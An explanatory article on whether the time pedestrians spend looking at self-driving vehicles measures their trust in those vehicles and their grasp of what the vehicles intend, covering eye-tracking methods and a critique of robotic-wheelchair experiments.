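# Pedestrian gaze duration as a measure of trust in self-driving cars and of their perceived intent

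## Why researchers time how long pedestrians look at automated vehicles

Pedestrian gaze duration is the total time a pedestrian spends looking at a vehicle during one encounter. Some researchers measure it for automated vehicles, which drive themselves, usually with nobody at the controls. They hope it can indicate whether the pedestrian trusts the vehicle and can tell what it is about to do, neither of which they can observe directly.

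Suppose a woman wants to cross a two-lane road with no crosswalk or traffic light. A car with an empty driver's seat approaches at 50 km/h, starts to brake when it is 39 metres away, and stops five seconds later, four metres short of her. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) animated this approach for a video experiment with 61 young adults in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*. The woman watches the car for those five seconds and then steps out. Her gaze could have several explanations. She may have doubted that the car would stop, or seen it stopping and doubted that it would stay stopped. She may also have felt perfectly safe and looked anyway, because the car took five seconds to stop and there was little else to watch.

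Encounters like hers are now ordinary in several American cities. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly 48% of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter had no rider aboard, so pedestrians there will often meet an empty car.

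### What pedestrians go by

Pedestrians learn most of what they know about an approaching car from how it moves. Lyu and colleagues call movement an implicit cue because braking, for example, both slows the car and lets people outside see that it is going to yield. An explicit cue, such as a hand wave or a lit-up icon, conveys information without changing the car's path. In their experiment, the car's movement dominated people's decisions to cross, whatever the car looked like.

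The earlier work that Lyu and colleagues review suggests that pedestrians rely more on how far away a car is than on how many seconds it will take to arrive. This is dangerous with fast cars, because a car 40 metres away arrives in about five seconds at 30 km/h but in under three at 50 km/h. Pedestrians find braking easier to read. When a car slows early and gently, they feel comfortable and set off quickly, and when it brakes hard, they back away.

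How a car drives also affects how much pedestrians trust it. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) had 30 people cross a virtual street in front of automated cars with three driving styles. Defensive cars reacted to a pedestrian from 50 metres away, normal ones from 30 and aggressive ones from 10. The more aggressive people found the driving, the less they trusted the cars. A traffic signal at the crossing weakened this effect considerably, perhaps because people expect an automated car to obey a red light however aggressively it drives.

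Pedestrians also look at the driver, whom an automated vehicle may not have. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a survey by Rasouli and Tsotsos, draws on older work in social psychology to list the functions of eye contact. Two of them matter at the kerb, where people get information from a face and learn that the other person is paying attention to them. An eye-tracking study by Dey and colleagues is consistent with this. As a car with a driver came closer, pedestrians' eyes moved gradually to the windshield in front of the driver's seat.

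It is doubtful how much pedestrians depend on eye contact with drivers when crossing. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* that pedestrians usually cannot make eye contact with the driver before they cross, although most say they do. In representative lighting, over 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking at 15 metres, and could not see the driver at all at 30 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, and AlAdawy and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of pedestrians would have started crossing before they could see the driver.

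A car that is stopping spends longer near the pedestrian. The braking car in the example above spends about its last four seconds of movement within 30 metres of the woman, and nearly three of them within 15. Once it has stopped, she can look at it for as long as she likes, and if it had a driver, she could look for a nod. So the absence of a driver probably matters little to pedestrians while a car is far away and fast, and more when it is near and slow, which is when they would like to know that somebody has seen them. *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions* (Liu, Hirayama and colleagues, 2020) describes a pedestrian in that position, who cannot tell whether the vehicle has detected her, whether it can keep her safe, or whether it will give way.

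Designers have tried to fill the gap with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which use lights, icons or text on a vehicle to show people outside what it will do. In Lyu and colleagues' videos, a cyan walking figure pulsed on the car's grille when the car was yielding. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, put a transparent cartoon chauffeur called Alfy on the windshield, who spoke, smiled and opened his arms when it was safe to cross. Existing reviews cover 22 designs from industry and more than 70 from academic research, but there is no agreed standard. One study cited by Bonneviot and colleagues concluded that the displays help only where the road has no traffic lights or marked crossing.

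### Trust, perceived intent and hesitation

Much of this research uses a definition of trust from Lee and See's work on people's reliance on automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Jayaraman and colleagues adopt this definition and take the goal to be crossing the street. They stress that trust is an attitude rather than an action. A person may walk out close in front of a car because they trust it, or because they are rushing to catch a bus.

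Researchers have not agreed on a definition of trust. Bonneviot and colleagues note that others treat it as a feeling, a set of beliefs or expectations, or a motivational state. They also report disagreement over whether distrust is the low end of trust or a separate state, and they lean towards the view that the two are separate but influence each other. If so, a long look at a car could be a sign of distrust, but a short look would not necessarily be a sign of trust, because the pedestrian may have no opinion of the car.

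Perceived intent is what the pedestrian believes the vehicle is about to do, mainly whether it will yield. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this by asking participants, after each encounter with a small automated vehicle, to rate on a five-point scale, from not at all to fully, how well they had understood its driving intentions. These ratings reflect how sure participants felt, so someone who misunderstood the vehicle could still give a high rating.

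Trust and perceived intent overlap in practice more than their definitions suggest. To score trust, Jayaraman and colleagues averaged ratings of the cars' competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and the participant's faith in them. Predictability is very close to perceived intent. A pedestrian who could not tell what the cars were going to do would presumably rate them as less predictable, which would lower the trust score. Any link between looking and such a score may therefore partly reflect confusion about what the car was doing.

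Hesitation is a delay or reversal in starting to cross. Unlike the other two, it is visible, and can be seen in waiting time, repeated starts and backward steps. *Wait or cross* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) links it to the absence of a driver, because some pedestrians become anxious and unsure without eye contact, nods and hand gestures, and they hesitate. But people also hesitate for other reasons, and even in everyday cases the three do not always occur together.

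A car approaches at a steady speed with a green light. The man at the kerb understands exactly what it will do, which is drive past him. He can still trust it to stay in its lane and to stop at the next red. (Whether he trusts it to help him cross, in Jayaraman and colleagues' sense, is a strange question to put to him, and it is hard to guess what he would answer.)

A pedestrian may know why a car has stopped for her and trust it completely, but still hesitate to cross because a second car is coming up behind to overtake it. Bonneviot and colleagues used this danger as the risky scenario in their survey.

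Ye and colleagues cite research on people who assume that an automated vehicle will always yield and therefore act aggressively around it. Such a person may walk out without hesitating or noticing whether the car is slowing. He trusts the car a great deal but has hardly any idea of its intent.

Jayaraman and colleagues found that pedestrians waited longer before crossing in conditions where they trusted the cars more, though they had expected the opposite. They suggest that trusting pedestrians felt less hurried. A simpler explanation is that trust was higher at crossings with a traffic signal, where anyone who pressed the button had to wait for the light to change. Either way, a long wait in that experiment was not a sign of distrust.

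### Why not simply ask?

Most of what researchers know about pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles comes from questionnaires. One problem with these is when the questions are asked. Jayaraman and colleagues' participants crossed the street six times in each condition and then gave one set of trust ratings for all six crossings, so the ratings cannot show whether trust fell during a particular crossing, such as one where the car braked late. Liu and colleagues asked after every encounter, which gives more detail, but by then participants had seen what the vehicle did, and hindsight may have made its intentions seem clearer than they were.

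Asking pedestrians questions during an encounter with a vehicle interrupts it. Researchers have partly avoided this by having people hold down a button for as long as they feel safe, or press one when they recognise what the vehicle is doing. This measures their responses during the encounter, but it adds a task that nobody performs on a real street and reminds people what the experimenters are interested in. Jayaraman and colleagues were worried about revealing their purpose, so they asked participants to carry numbered balls across the road and put them in matching boxes, which made crossing just part of the job.

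People can also be wrong about their own behavior. Some pedestrians believe they make eye contact with drivers at distances where, as AlAdawy and colleagues showed, most people cannot see the driver at all. These pedestrians would sincerely report the same mistaken belief on a questionnaire.

Researchers cannot observe trust or perceived intent directly, so they need a proxy, something observable to measure instead. Looking is an attractive candidate because people who are uncertain seek information, and the easiest way for a pedestrian to get some is to look. *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand Its Driving* (2020), a follow-up by Liu's group, treats looking at the vehicle as a sign that the pedestrian wants information from it. An eye tracker, worn as glasses or built into a headset or screen, can record the looking from start to finish without asking the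 pedestrian any questions. In principle, a vehicle's own cameras might one day pick up something similar on the street, where questionnaires are impractical, though this would be much harder.

A proxy is useful only if it changes when what it measures changes and stays fairly stable otherwise. Jayaraman and colleagues warn that this is a lot to expect of any behaviour, since behaviour also depends on people's workload, their surroundings and how much they have noticed.

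### How researchers stage the encounter

In an online survey that took about 25 minutes, Bonneviot and colleagues showed 731 people short clips made from still images and asked how they would feel and act. Surveys like this reach many people cheaply, but they record what people imagine they would do.

In a video study, participants watch a car approach on a screen and press a key when they would cross. Lyu and colleagues showed 61 participants 50 clips each, about 19 seconds long, while an eye tracker at the screen recorded their gaze. Video lets researchers show everyone exactly the same approaching car. Participants don't have to walk and can't be harmed, so they may take more risks than they would at a real kerb.

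Virtual reality puts the participant inside the scene. Jayaraman and colleagues used a headset and a treadmill that allows walking in any direction, so their 30 participants, 28 of them college students, could walk up to the road, wait and cross. Ye and colleagues, who used virtual reality to show convoys of automated trucks to 603 people, value the method because it is safe and repeatable and lets researchers simulate traffic that does not exist yet.

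In a Wizard of Oz study, participants believe that a real vehicle is driving itself while a hidden person controls it. In one such experiment, the driver sat at the wheel dressed as a car seat. Liu and colleagues used a robotic wheelchair that could follow a set route but could not recognise pedestrians. They told their ten participants that it could recognise them, and an experimenter stopped it by remote control when necessary. The wheelchair really did come towards people, but at no more than one metre per second, which is slower than most people walk, so participants probably did not feel about it as they would about a car at 50 km/h.

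Observing pedestrians on real roads avoids pretence, because cameras at a crossing film people making their own trips and facing real risk. Ye and colleagues point out that video does not reveal why people cross when they do and can only capture traffic that is already there. For years the second limitation largely ruled out studying driverless cars this way. It no longer does in the cities where Waymo operates, although Liu's, Jayaraman's and Lyu's participants all met their vehicles in staged encounters, away from ordinary traffic.

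## What gaze duration is and how it is counted

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point from moment to moment. To turn that record into a gaze duration in seconds, researchers have to decide which places count as the car and how to treat blinks and the jumps the eyes make from one spot to another. Research teams decide these things differently, so their gaze durations can differ even when their pedestrians behave alike.

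### From the eye to a point in the scene

Most eye trackers film the eye with a small camera, and software uses the pupil's position in the image to estimate where the person is looking. To calibrate the software, the participant first looks at points in known positions. Lyu and colleagues used a nine-point calibration in which each participant followed a small animated object around a screen. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual reality experiment on crossing a four-lane street, also used a nine-point calibration for its headset.

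After calibration, the tracker records a gaze point many times a second, and each one is called a sample. Lyu and colleagues' tracker took 600 samples a second, and the headset in the four-lane experiment took 120. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) recorded 20 a second while people walked across the path of automated shuttles in a virtual shopping street. That rate is enough for adding up several seconds of looking, since each sample stands for 0.05 seconds.

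The gaze point is never exact. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* reports an error of 0.5 to 1.1 degrees of the field of view for its headset. A car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 1.3 degrees at 80 metres, so an error of 1.1 degrees can place a pedestrian's gaze on the road beside the car when she is looking straight at it. At 15 metres the car takes up nearly 7 degrees, and the same error matters little. Gaze durations are therefore least reliable early in an encounter, when the car is still far away.

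Changes in light can also cause errors. The centre of the pupil shifts when the pupil shrinks, so the tracker can register a movement when the eye has stayed still (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*). Outdoors, a cloud moving off the sun could cause this.

### Deciding what counts as the car

Researchers mark out a region of the scene, called an area of interest, and count the looks that land in it. In a video study, everyone sees the same film, so one set of areas works for all participants. Lyu and colleagues drew four areas that moved with the car, covering its grille, hood, windshield and roof. They did not count looks at the wheels or any looks before the third second of each clip, when the car began to brake or show its display.

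A virtual reality system tracks the position of every object, so it can work out where a participant's gaze lands. For each gaze sample, Jayaraman and colleagues' simulation drew a straight line, or ray, from the participant's eye in the direction of gaze and recorded which of seven areas it hit. One area was for approaching cars, and another was for looks in the direction the cars came from when the road was empty. Overall, participants spent 18.7% of their time looking at approaching cars and 2.9% checking the empty road. Looks at the empty road don't count toward gaze duration on a vehicle, although the participants were presumably thinking about cars.

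Eye-tracking glasses are harder to work with. They film the scene with a second camera that turns with the wearer's head, so the car appears in different places in each participant's recording. Often a person has to watch the recording and write down what the wearer was looking at. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, cite a figure of nine minutes of coding for each minute of recording. They also cite an experiment in which coders were more likely to assign a gaze point to a person than to an object at the same distance from that point. This could distort a comparison between a car with a driver and an empty one, because coders might count a gaze point near the driver as a look at the driver, but not count one equally near an empty seat as a look at the seat.

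For the robotic wheelchair experiment in *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand Its Driving*, Liu's group used eye-tracking glasses. They drew a circle around each gaze point, 108 pixels across in a picture 1,080 pixels high, to represent the central part of the participant's vision. They counted a look if any part of the wheelchair overlapped the circle. A participant watching the ground just in front of the wheelchair would have counted as looking at it, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues' ray would have hit the ground. For the same pedestrian, the circle therefore gives a gaze duration at least as long as the ray does.

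There is no correct size for an area of interest. Hooge and Nyström's group recommends a margin around the object at least as wide as the eye tracker's error, and much larger areas where the scene contains little else. They also suggest repeating the analysis with slightly different areas to check that the result does not depend on their exact boundaries.

### Jumps and blinks

When people look at a scene, their eyes pause on one spot, which is a fixation, and then jump to the next, which is a saccade. The eye keeps drifting and trembling during a fixation, as *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal* describes, so software needs a rule, called a fixation filter, to tell fixations from saccades. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers for *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and found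 that definitions of both terms varied widely. The researchers' background and experience did not seem to explain the variation.

A common filter identifies saccades by their speed. Li and colleagues treated any eye movement faster than 100 degrees per second as a saccade. Another study, quoted by Hooge and Nuthmann's group, used a threshold of 30 degrees per second and added conditions on acceleration and distance.

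If gaze speed is calculated from neighbouring samples, a threshold of 100 degrees per second at 20 samples a second means that the gaze has to move more than 5 degrees between samples to register as a jump. A whole car 15 metres away is less than 7 degrees wide, so the filter would miss most jumps from its hood to its windshield and record one long fixation where a faster tracker might detect three or four. This hardly affects Li and colleagues' results, since they report total looking time and not the number of fixations.

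Filters can also misclassify eye movements when a person watches a moving object. A car that passes four metres in front of a pedestrian at 50 km/h crosses her view at about 200 degrees per second at its closest point. If she turns her head to keep it in sight, the filter may classify part of her continuous gaze at the car as a saccade.

The tracker loses the eye during a blink. Li and colleagues filled gaps shorter than 0.4 seconds if the participant was looking at the same object before and after, assuming these were blinks. They then labelled any remaining stretch shorter than 0.1 seconds as noise. Filling the gaps is sensible, because someone who blinks while watching a shuttle is still watching it, but it gives longer gaze durations than leaving the gaps empty.

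### The four measures

Once every sample has a label, the arithmetic is short.

- Gaze duration: D = n ÷ f, where n is the number of samples on the vehicle and f is the number of samples per second.
- Gaze share: S = D ÷ T, where T is the length of the period in which the researchers measured.
- Number of fixations: N, the count of separate fixations on the vehicle.
- Average fixation duration: F = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) ÷ N, where each d is the length of one fixation.

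Gaze duration equals N × F if a study counts only the samples that belong to fixations. Jayaraman and colleagues counted every sample on the vehicle, so their total also includes the time spent in short jumps between parts of the vehicle.

The four measures can give different results for who looked more. Suppose Rosa and Piet each stand at a kerb while a car approaches. Rosa waits for the whole encounter, which lasts ten seconds, while Piet steps out after five. The researchers count each person's fixations on the car until that person steps out.

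| Measure | Rosa | Piet | Who is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 12 | 5 | Rosa |
| Average fixation duration | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | Piet |
| Gaze duration | 4.8 s | 4.0 s | Rosa |
| Measured period | 10 s | 5 s | |
| Gaze share | 48% | 80% | Piet |

A researcher who reads a long total as distrust would say that Rosa trusts the car less. One who reads a high share that way would pick Piet. Had they divided both totals by the full ten seconds, Piet's share would have fallen to 40% and Rosa would have led on that measure as well. (Dividing by waiting time has its own cost, because a long wait may itself be a sign of hesitation.)

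The filter and the treatment of blinks can also change these figures. If the filter missed every second jump in Rosa's record, her twelve fixations would become six of 0.8 seconds, the same average as Piet's, but her gaze duration would stay at 4.8 seconds. If Piet blinked three times while staring at the car and lost 0.3 seconds each time, filling the gaps would raise his total to 4.9 seconds, more than Rosa's. In general, the choice of filter affects the total much less than it affects the number or average length of fixations, but the total is sensitive to blinks.

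It is also unclear what a long average fixation means. Lyu and colleagues follow the common view that it reflects more mental effort. But Hooge and Nuthmann's group summarises a literature review in which fixations became shorter as simulated flying and driving became harder. A pedestrian at a kerb is doing a different task, so it is hard to predict whether their fixations would get longer or shorter as that task became harder.

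*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of chatbot layouts, traces gaze share back to studies by Fitts and colleagues of how people scan instruments. Jayaraman and colleagues calculated gaze share separately for waiting, crossing and the rest of the task. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual reality study of pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, also gives its gaze results as percentages, whereas Li and colleagues give the number of seconds before and during crossing separately. Converting between percentages and seconds requires knowing how long each period lasted.

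People also differ in how much they look at things in general. In its first wheelchair experiment, Liu's group standardised gaze durations for each participant, which puts people who stare and people who glance on one scale. In the follow-up, the group kept the raw seconds, reasoning that a vehicle on the street would have no data on a pedestrian's usual gaze habits.

### One name for several things

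Hooge and Nuthmann's group lists looking time, dwell time, total fixation time and glance duration as names for the time someone spends looking at an area, and their definitions can differ substantially. One international standard, written for drivers who look from the road to the dashboard, counts the jump that brings the eyes to the area as part of that time. In research on reading, "gaze duration" means the time on a word before the eyes first leave it. If a pedestrian watched a car for one second, checked the other lane and then watched the car for three more seconds, the gaze duration would be one second by the reading definition and four seconds in the pedestrian studies covered here.

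Reviewers can mix up the measures. *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, by Wang, Tran and Tomitsch, reviews nine experiments, six of which used eye tracking. It lists Jayaraman and colleagues' measure as the duration of fixations, although that study did not separate fixations from saccades. The difference in seconds is probably small, but someone who compared average fixation durations across the reviewed experiments would be comparing different measures.

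Fuller reporting would help. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) published a *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking*. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review from another field, recommends reporting the filter's numerical thresholds, how blinks were treated and why any participants or trials were excluded.

### Trials without a look

Eye trackers sometimes detect no look at the car from a pedestrian. Lyu and colleagues collected 3,000 trials from 60 people. They dropped 250 because the tracker had captured less than 70% of the gaze samples for five participants, and another 252, about one in eleven of the rest, because it had recorded no fixation in any of the four areas.

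They suggest that the participant may have pressed the key to cross in the first three seconds, before the areas existed, or may have been looking at the wheels, the road or the scenery. People pressed the key that early in only 118 trials, so at least 134 of the 252 must have some other cause.

The early deciders matter most when gaze is used to measure trust. They chose to cross when the car was still about 40 metres away or more and had not begun to brake. Some may have been careless or judged the gap wide enough, but others may have been the most confident people in the experiment. If confident people look less, excluding the early deciders makes the average gaze duration too long. It probably also weakens any measured link between confidence and short looks, because the shortest looks are missing.

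Researchers can avoid some of this data loss. When the tracker is working and the pedestrian looks elsewhere, zero is a valid gaze duration, so they can keep the trial. Average fixation duration has no value without a fixation, so a study that relies on it has to drop these trials. Recording zero would be wrong for the early deciders, who very likely looked at the car before they pressed the key. Counting from the moment the car appeared would have kept them in the data.

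Signal loss may not be random. A long gap in a screen tracker's record can mean that the participant looked away from the screen, so the five people Lyu and colleagues excluded may have included some who watched the car least. Li and colleagues kept 537 of 612 trials and report dropping the rest because of false starts and lost tracking, which seem more like ordinary equipment trouble.

### Looking and attending

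Even a perfect tracker would show only where the eyes pointed, and people don't always mentally process what they look at. Hooge and Nyström's group describes search experiments in which people look directly at their target, keep searching and come back to it later. These results contradict the strict form of the eye–mind hypothesis, the idea that people are mentally processing whatever they are looking at, which many researchers rely on.

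People's minds can also wander while they keep looking at something. In one experiment that Hooge and Nuthmann's group describes, four people read a whole novel on a screen and pressed a button whenever they noticed their minds wandering. Before those moments, their eyes rested longer on each word, and whether the word was common or rare did not affect that time as it does in normal reading. A later study, which detected mind wandering by whether readers missed errors in the text, did not find longer fixations. So when attention lapses, looking time may rise or stay the same. Gaze duration includes the time a pedestrian spends looking at a stopped car while thinking about something else, just as it includes time spent studying the car for signs of movement.

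People can also attend to something without looking at it, but objects in the corner of the eye become hard to recognise when similar objects crowd around them. A pedestrian looking at the far kerb should easily keep track of a single car on an empty road, but may need to look directly at a car in a line of traffic. A short gaze duration could therefore mean either that she was ignoring the car or that she could monitor it well without looking at it.

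Hooge and Nyström's group describes a simple way to find out how far people can look away from an object and still see it. An experimenter moves a pen slowly away from the object while the observer follows the pen with their eyes and says when the object disappears. Researchers could do something similar with a car in a virtual street before they decide how much to infer from a pedestrian not looking at it. Hooge and Nuthmann's group quotes the reading researcher Keith Rayner as saying that the eyes and attention go together in most everyday tasks. A look at a car therefore makes it more likely that the pedestrian has noticed it.

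## Gaze duration as a sign that the vehicle's intent is unclear

A pedestrian who has noticed a car still has to work out what it is going to do. In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions*, Liu and colleagues proposed that the time she spends looking at an automated vehicle indicates how well she has managed this. Most earlier studies had asked people whether they understood the vehicle, and Liu's group wanted an objective measure. Their argument has four steps:

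1. Pedestrians look at an automated vehicle to learn what it intends to do.
2. They stop looking once they believe they understand.
3. So the less they understand, the longer they look.
4. So a long look indicates poor understanding.

Liu and colleagues found that less understanding of the vehicle's intent went with longer looking at it. The final inference, from a long look to poor understanding, is the weakest, although it would be the useful one because a designer or a vehicle could observe only the look.

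### Why looking might track understanding

The argument relies on Endsley's model of situation awareness, in which people first perceive what is around them, then comprehend what it means, then predict what will happen next. For example, a pedestrian perceives that a car is 30 metres away and slowing, comprehends that it is giving way, and predicts that it will stop short of her.

Liu's group added a loop in which a pedestrian who cannot comprehend what the vehicle intends goes back to looking at it until she believes she understands. Each pass takes time, so her total looking time should grow with her confusion. In this account, a pedestrian who wrongly concludes that the car will stop leaves the loop as early as one who is right. Zhao et al. (2023) also draw on situation awareness and treat gaze as the main visible sign of what a pedestrian is thinking before crossing.

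Liu and colleagues cite five studies, all about reading, as evidence that looking time reflects understanding. Two of them used readers' eye movements to try to estimate how well the readers felt they had understood a document. Reading makes the idea plausible, because people slow down and reread when a passage is hard.

Looking longer usually helps a confused reader, who can take as long as she likes and has all the information she needs on the page. A confused pedestrian may not have time to look longer, because she has to finish before the vehicle reaches her. She may also learn nothing by it if the vehicle has not yet begun to brake.

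### The wheelchair experiment

Liu and colleagues tested their hypothesis with the robotic wheelchair they controlled in secret. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 29, seven men and three women, none of whom had encountered an automated vehicle before. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and walked at a normal pace between two points while the wheelchair took one of three routes, chosen at random. It crossed the person's path, came straight towards them, or stayed out of their way.

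In the first 20 encounters, an experimenter sat in the wheelchair and steered it with a joystick. In the next 20, the seat was empty and the wheelchair seemed to drive itself. It had no brake lights, turn signals or display, so pedestrians could judge its intent only from its movement and, in the first 20 encounters, from the driver.

After every encounter, participants rated their understanding from 1 (completely did not understand) to 5 (fully understood), and at the end the experimenters interviewed each participant. The experimenters added a few encounters because some participants' long eyelashes disturbed the eye tracker, and they lost three others because of equipment trouble. This left 198 manual and 204 automated encounters.

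Participants found the automated wheelchair harder to understand than the manual one, and six of the ten looked at it for significantly longer. Three showed no clear difference, and one looked at it for less time.

To relate looking to understanding, Liu and colleagues first standardised each person's gaze durations:

z = (t − μ) ÷ σ

Each score is (t − μ)/σ, where t is the gaze duration in one encounter, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that person's gaze durations over all encounters. For someone who looks for 4 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a 7-second look scores 1.5. The correlation between these scores and the ratings was −0.53 for the automated wheelchair and −0.19 for the manual one.

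### How strong the link is

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is 28% for −0.53 and about 4% for −0.19. So even with the automated wheelchair, a straight-line relationship with the ratings leaves 72% of the variation in looking time unexplained. That variation may have come from the route, the wheelchair's movements, the participant's interest or errors in the recording.

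The 204 encounters also came from only ten people, and encounters with the same person are similar, so −0.53 is less certain than it would be with 204 different people. Standardising does not fully solve this, because Liu and colleagues calculated each person's average from manual and automated encounters together. Someone who always looked longer at the automated wheelchair would therefore score high in most automated encounters. If that person also gave it low ratings throughout, the correlation would be stronger even if how long they looked never changed with their understanding from one encounter to the next.

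*What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand*, a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, gives looking times in seconds. It describes 13 participants, but the wheelchair, the glasses and the age range are the same as in the first experiment. Both papers have 198 manual and 204 automated encounters, and in both, equipment trouble caused the loss of three of participant 3's manual encounters. The samples probably overlap, so the follow-up is better read as a closer analysis of much the same data than as a replication.

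The table gives the median looking time for each rating. The numbers of encounters come from the percentages in the paper.

| Rated understanding | Automated: encounters | Automated: median look | Manual: encounters | Manual: median look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Completely did not understand | 7 | 6.2 s | 2 | 3.2 s |
| 2. Did not understand much | 39 | 4.5 s | 9 | 3.1 s |
| 3. Neutral | 43 | 4.3 s | 30 | 2.8 s |
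| 4. Mostly understood | 90 | 3.9 s | 73 | 2.5 s |
| 5. Fully understood | 25 | 2.2 s | 84 | 1.7 s |

Looking time falls as understanding rises, as the hypothesis predicts. But for the automated wheelchair, most of the fall is at the two ends of the scale, and the top row is based on seven encounters. The medians for "did not understand much" and "mostly understood" differ by only 0.6 seconds, while the middle half of looking times within each of those ratings spans about three or four seconds.

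The statistical tests in the first paper support this. Participants who fully understood the automated wheelchair looked at it for less time than those who gave any other rating, but gaze duration did not differ reliably between neighbouring lower ratings. Gaze duration was therefore better at identifying encounters that people found perfectly clear than at distinguishing confusing encounters from slightly unclear ones.

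### Looking to learn, and stopping when one knows

The idea that pedestrians look to learn a vehicle's intent fits the wheelchair well, because its movement was almost the only clue they had. It fits other vehicles less well, because pedestrians may learn their intent without looking. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Causal Discovery for Pedestrians-Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle Interactions with eHMIs*, gave a similar wheelchair a loudspeaker that announced "I will stop".

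People also look at vehicles whose intent they already know. When the wheelchair came straight towards them, participants had to judge which side to pass on and how much room it would leave, even if they were sure it would keep going.

It is harder to check that people stop looking once they understand. Liu and colleagues recorded total looking time and one rating afterwards, so their data don't show when people understood. Someone who understood after one second and kept watching for three more would produce the same data as someone who understood after four and then looked away. Researchers could tell the two apart by having people wear an eye tracker and press a button when they recognise the vehicle's intent, then checking whether they look away from the vehicle soon afterwards. Fuest and colleagues, whose work Liu's group reviews, used such a button to measure how quickly people recognised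 a vehicle's intent, but did not compare those times with how well people understood it.

Pedestrians may also keep looking after they understand a vehicle's intent, because that intent can change. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, point out that a pedestrian who reads "you go first" on a display may not know how long she has before the car sets off again. She therefore has good reason to keep watching, even though she understands the car's present intent.

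But confused people may look away early. Liu and colleagues told participants to keep away from the wheelchair if its behaviour threatened them. Those who kept away had less need to watch it, even if they never worked out what it was doing.

Even if people look at a vehicle to learn its intent and stop looking once they know it, confusing behaviour may also lengthen gaze by prolonging the encounter. For example, a wheelchair that stops, starts and stops again stays in front of the pedestrian for longer. If she watched it for half of every encounter, her gaze duration would rise with the length of the encounter, whatever she was thinking. Measuring gaze as a share of the encounter would reveal this, but Liu and colleagues analysed total seconds.

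### From a long look back to confusion

Even if confusion always makes people look longer, people who look for a long time are not necessarily confused, just as not everyone with a cough has the flu. The inference works only if confusion is common among people who look for a long time, so other causes of long looks have to be rare.

The follow-up's figures allow a rough estimate of how well gaze duration identifies encounters in which the vehicle's intent is unclear. If a long look is one of more than 4.5 seconds, and looking times within each rating follow a bell-shaped curve, about 82 of the 204 automated encounters would include a long look. The participant would have reported little or no understanding in about 25 of these, and would have reported understanding mostly or fully in about 37.

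So a long look raises the chance of poor understanding from 23% to about 31%, but good understanding is still more likely. Real looking times tend to have a tail of very long looks, which would change these numbers somewhat. A higher cut-off gives a better indication but misses most of the encounters that people found confusing. (The group used the same data to propose time limits for vehicles to make themselves understood.)

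Pedestrians may also watch a vehicle closely because they feel unsafe, even when they know exactly what it will do. In the follow-up, participants rated how safe they had felt and how well they had understood, and looking time varied with both. The median look at the automated wheelchair was 5.5 seconds when participants felt slightly in danger and 2.2 seconds when they felt very safe.

Liu and colleagues combine the two findings by proposing that people who do not understand the automated vehicle watch it longer to keep it from becoming a danger to them. This explanation is reasonable, but looking time alone does not show whether confusion or danger made people look longer.

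The 2025 wheelchair experiment suggests that unclear intent and perceived danger will be hard to separate. Liu and colleagues asked 42 people to rate six things after each of 504 encounters. Ratings of understanding correlated with ratings of danger (−0.67), trust (0.68) and hesitation (−0.70), all more strongly than understanding correlated with looking time in the first experiment. A measure that correlates with one of these feelings will probably correlate with the others to some extent. To show that gaze duration reflects unclear intent specifically, researchers would have to make the intent unclear without making the encounter feel more dangerous, or the reverse.

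### Curiosity, practice and hindsight

Most people had never seen an empty wheelchair drive itself, and they might well have stared at it out of curiosity. Liu and colleagues accept that they could not rule this out, but they argue that looking time was still related to understanding, so participants must have looked longer when they did not understand.

The reply addresses one kind of curiosity, the kind that stays constant across encounters. If each participant had looked at the automated wheelchair for an extra second in every encounter out of interest, average gaze duration would have risen, but its correlation with understanding would not have changed. Constant curiosity could explain why people looked longer at the automated wheelchair than at the manual one, but not why they looked longer in the encounters they found confusing.

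Curiosity usually fades, however. A participant is probably most curious about the empty wheelchair, and least sure what it will do, in the first few encounters. By the twentieth, she has seen all the routes several times and has lost interest. Her looks get shorter and her ratings get higher, and this alone would produce a negative correlation, even if confusion never made her look longer. The authors' reply does not address this possibility. They could have tested it with their existing data by calculating the correlation separately for early and late encounters, or by comparing encounters at the same place in the sequence.

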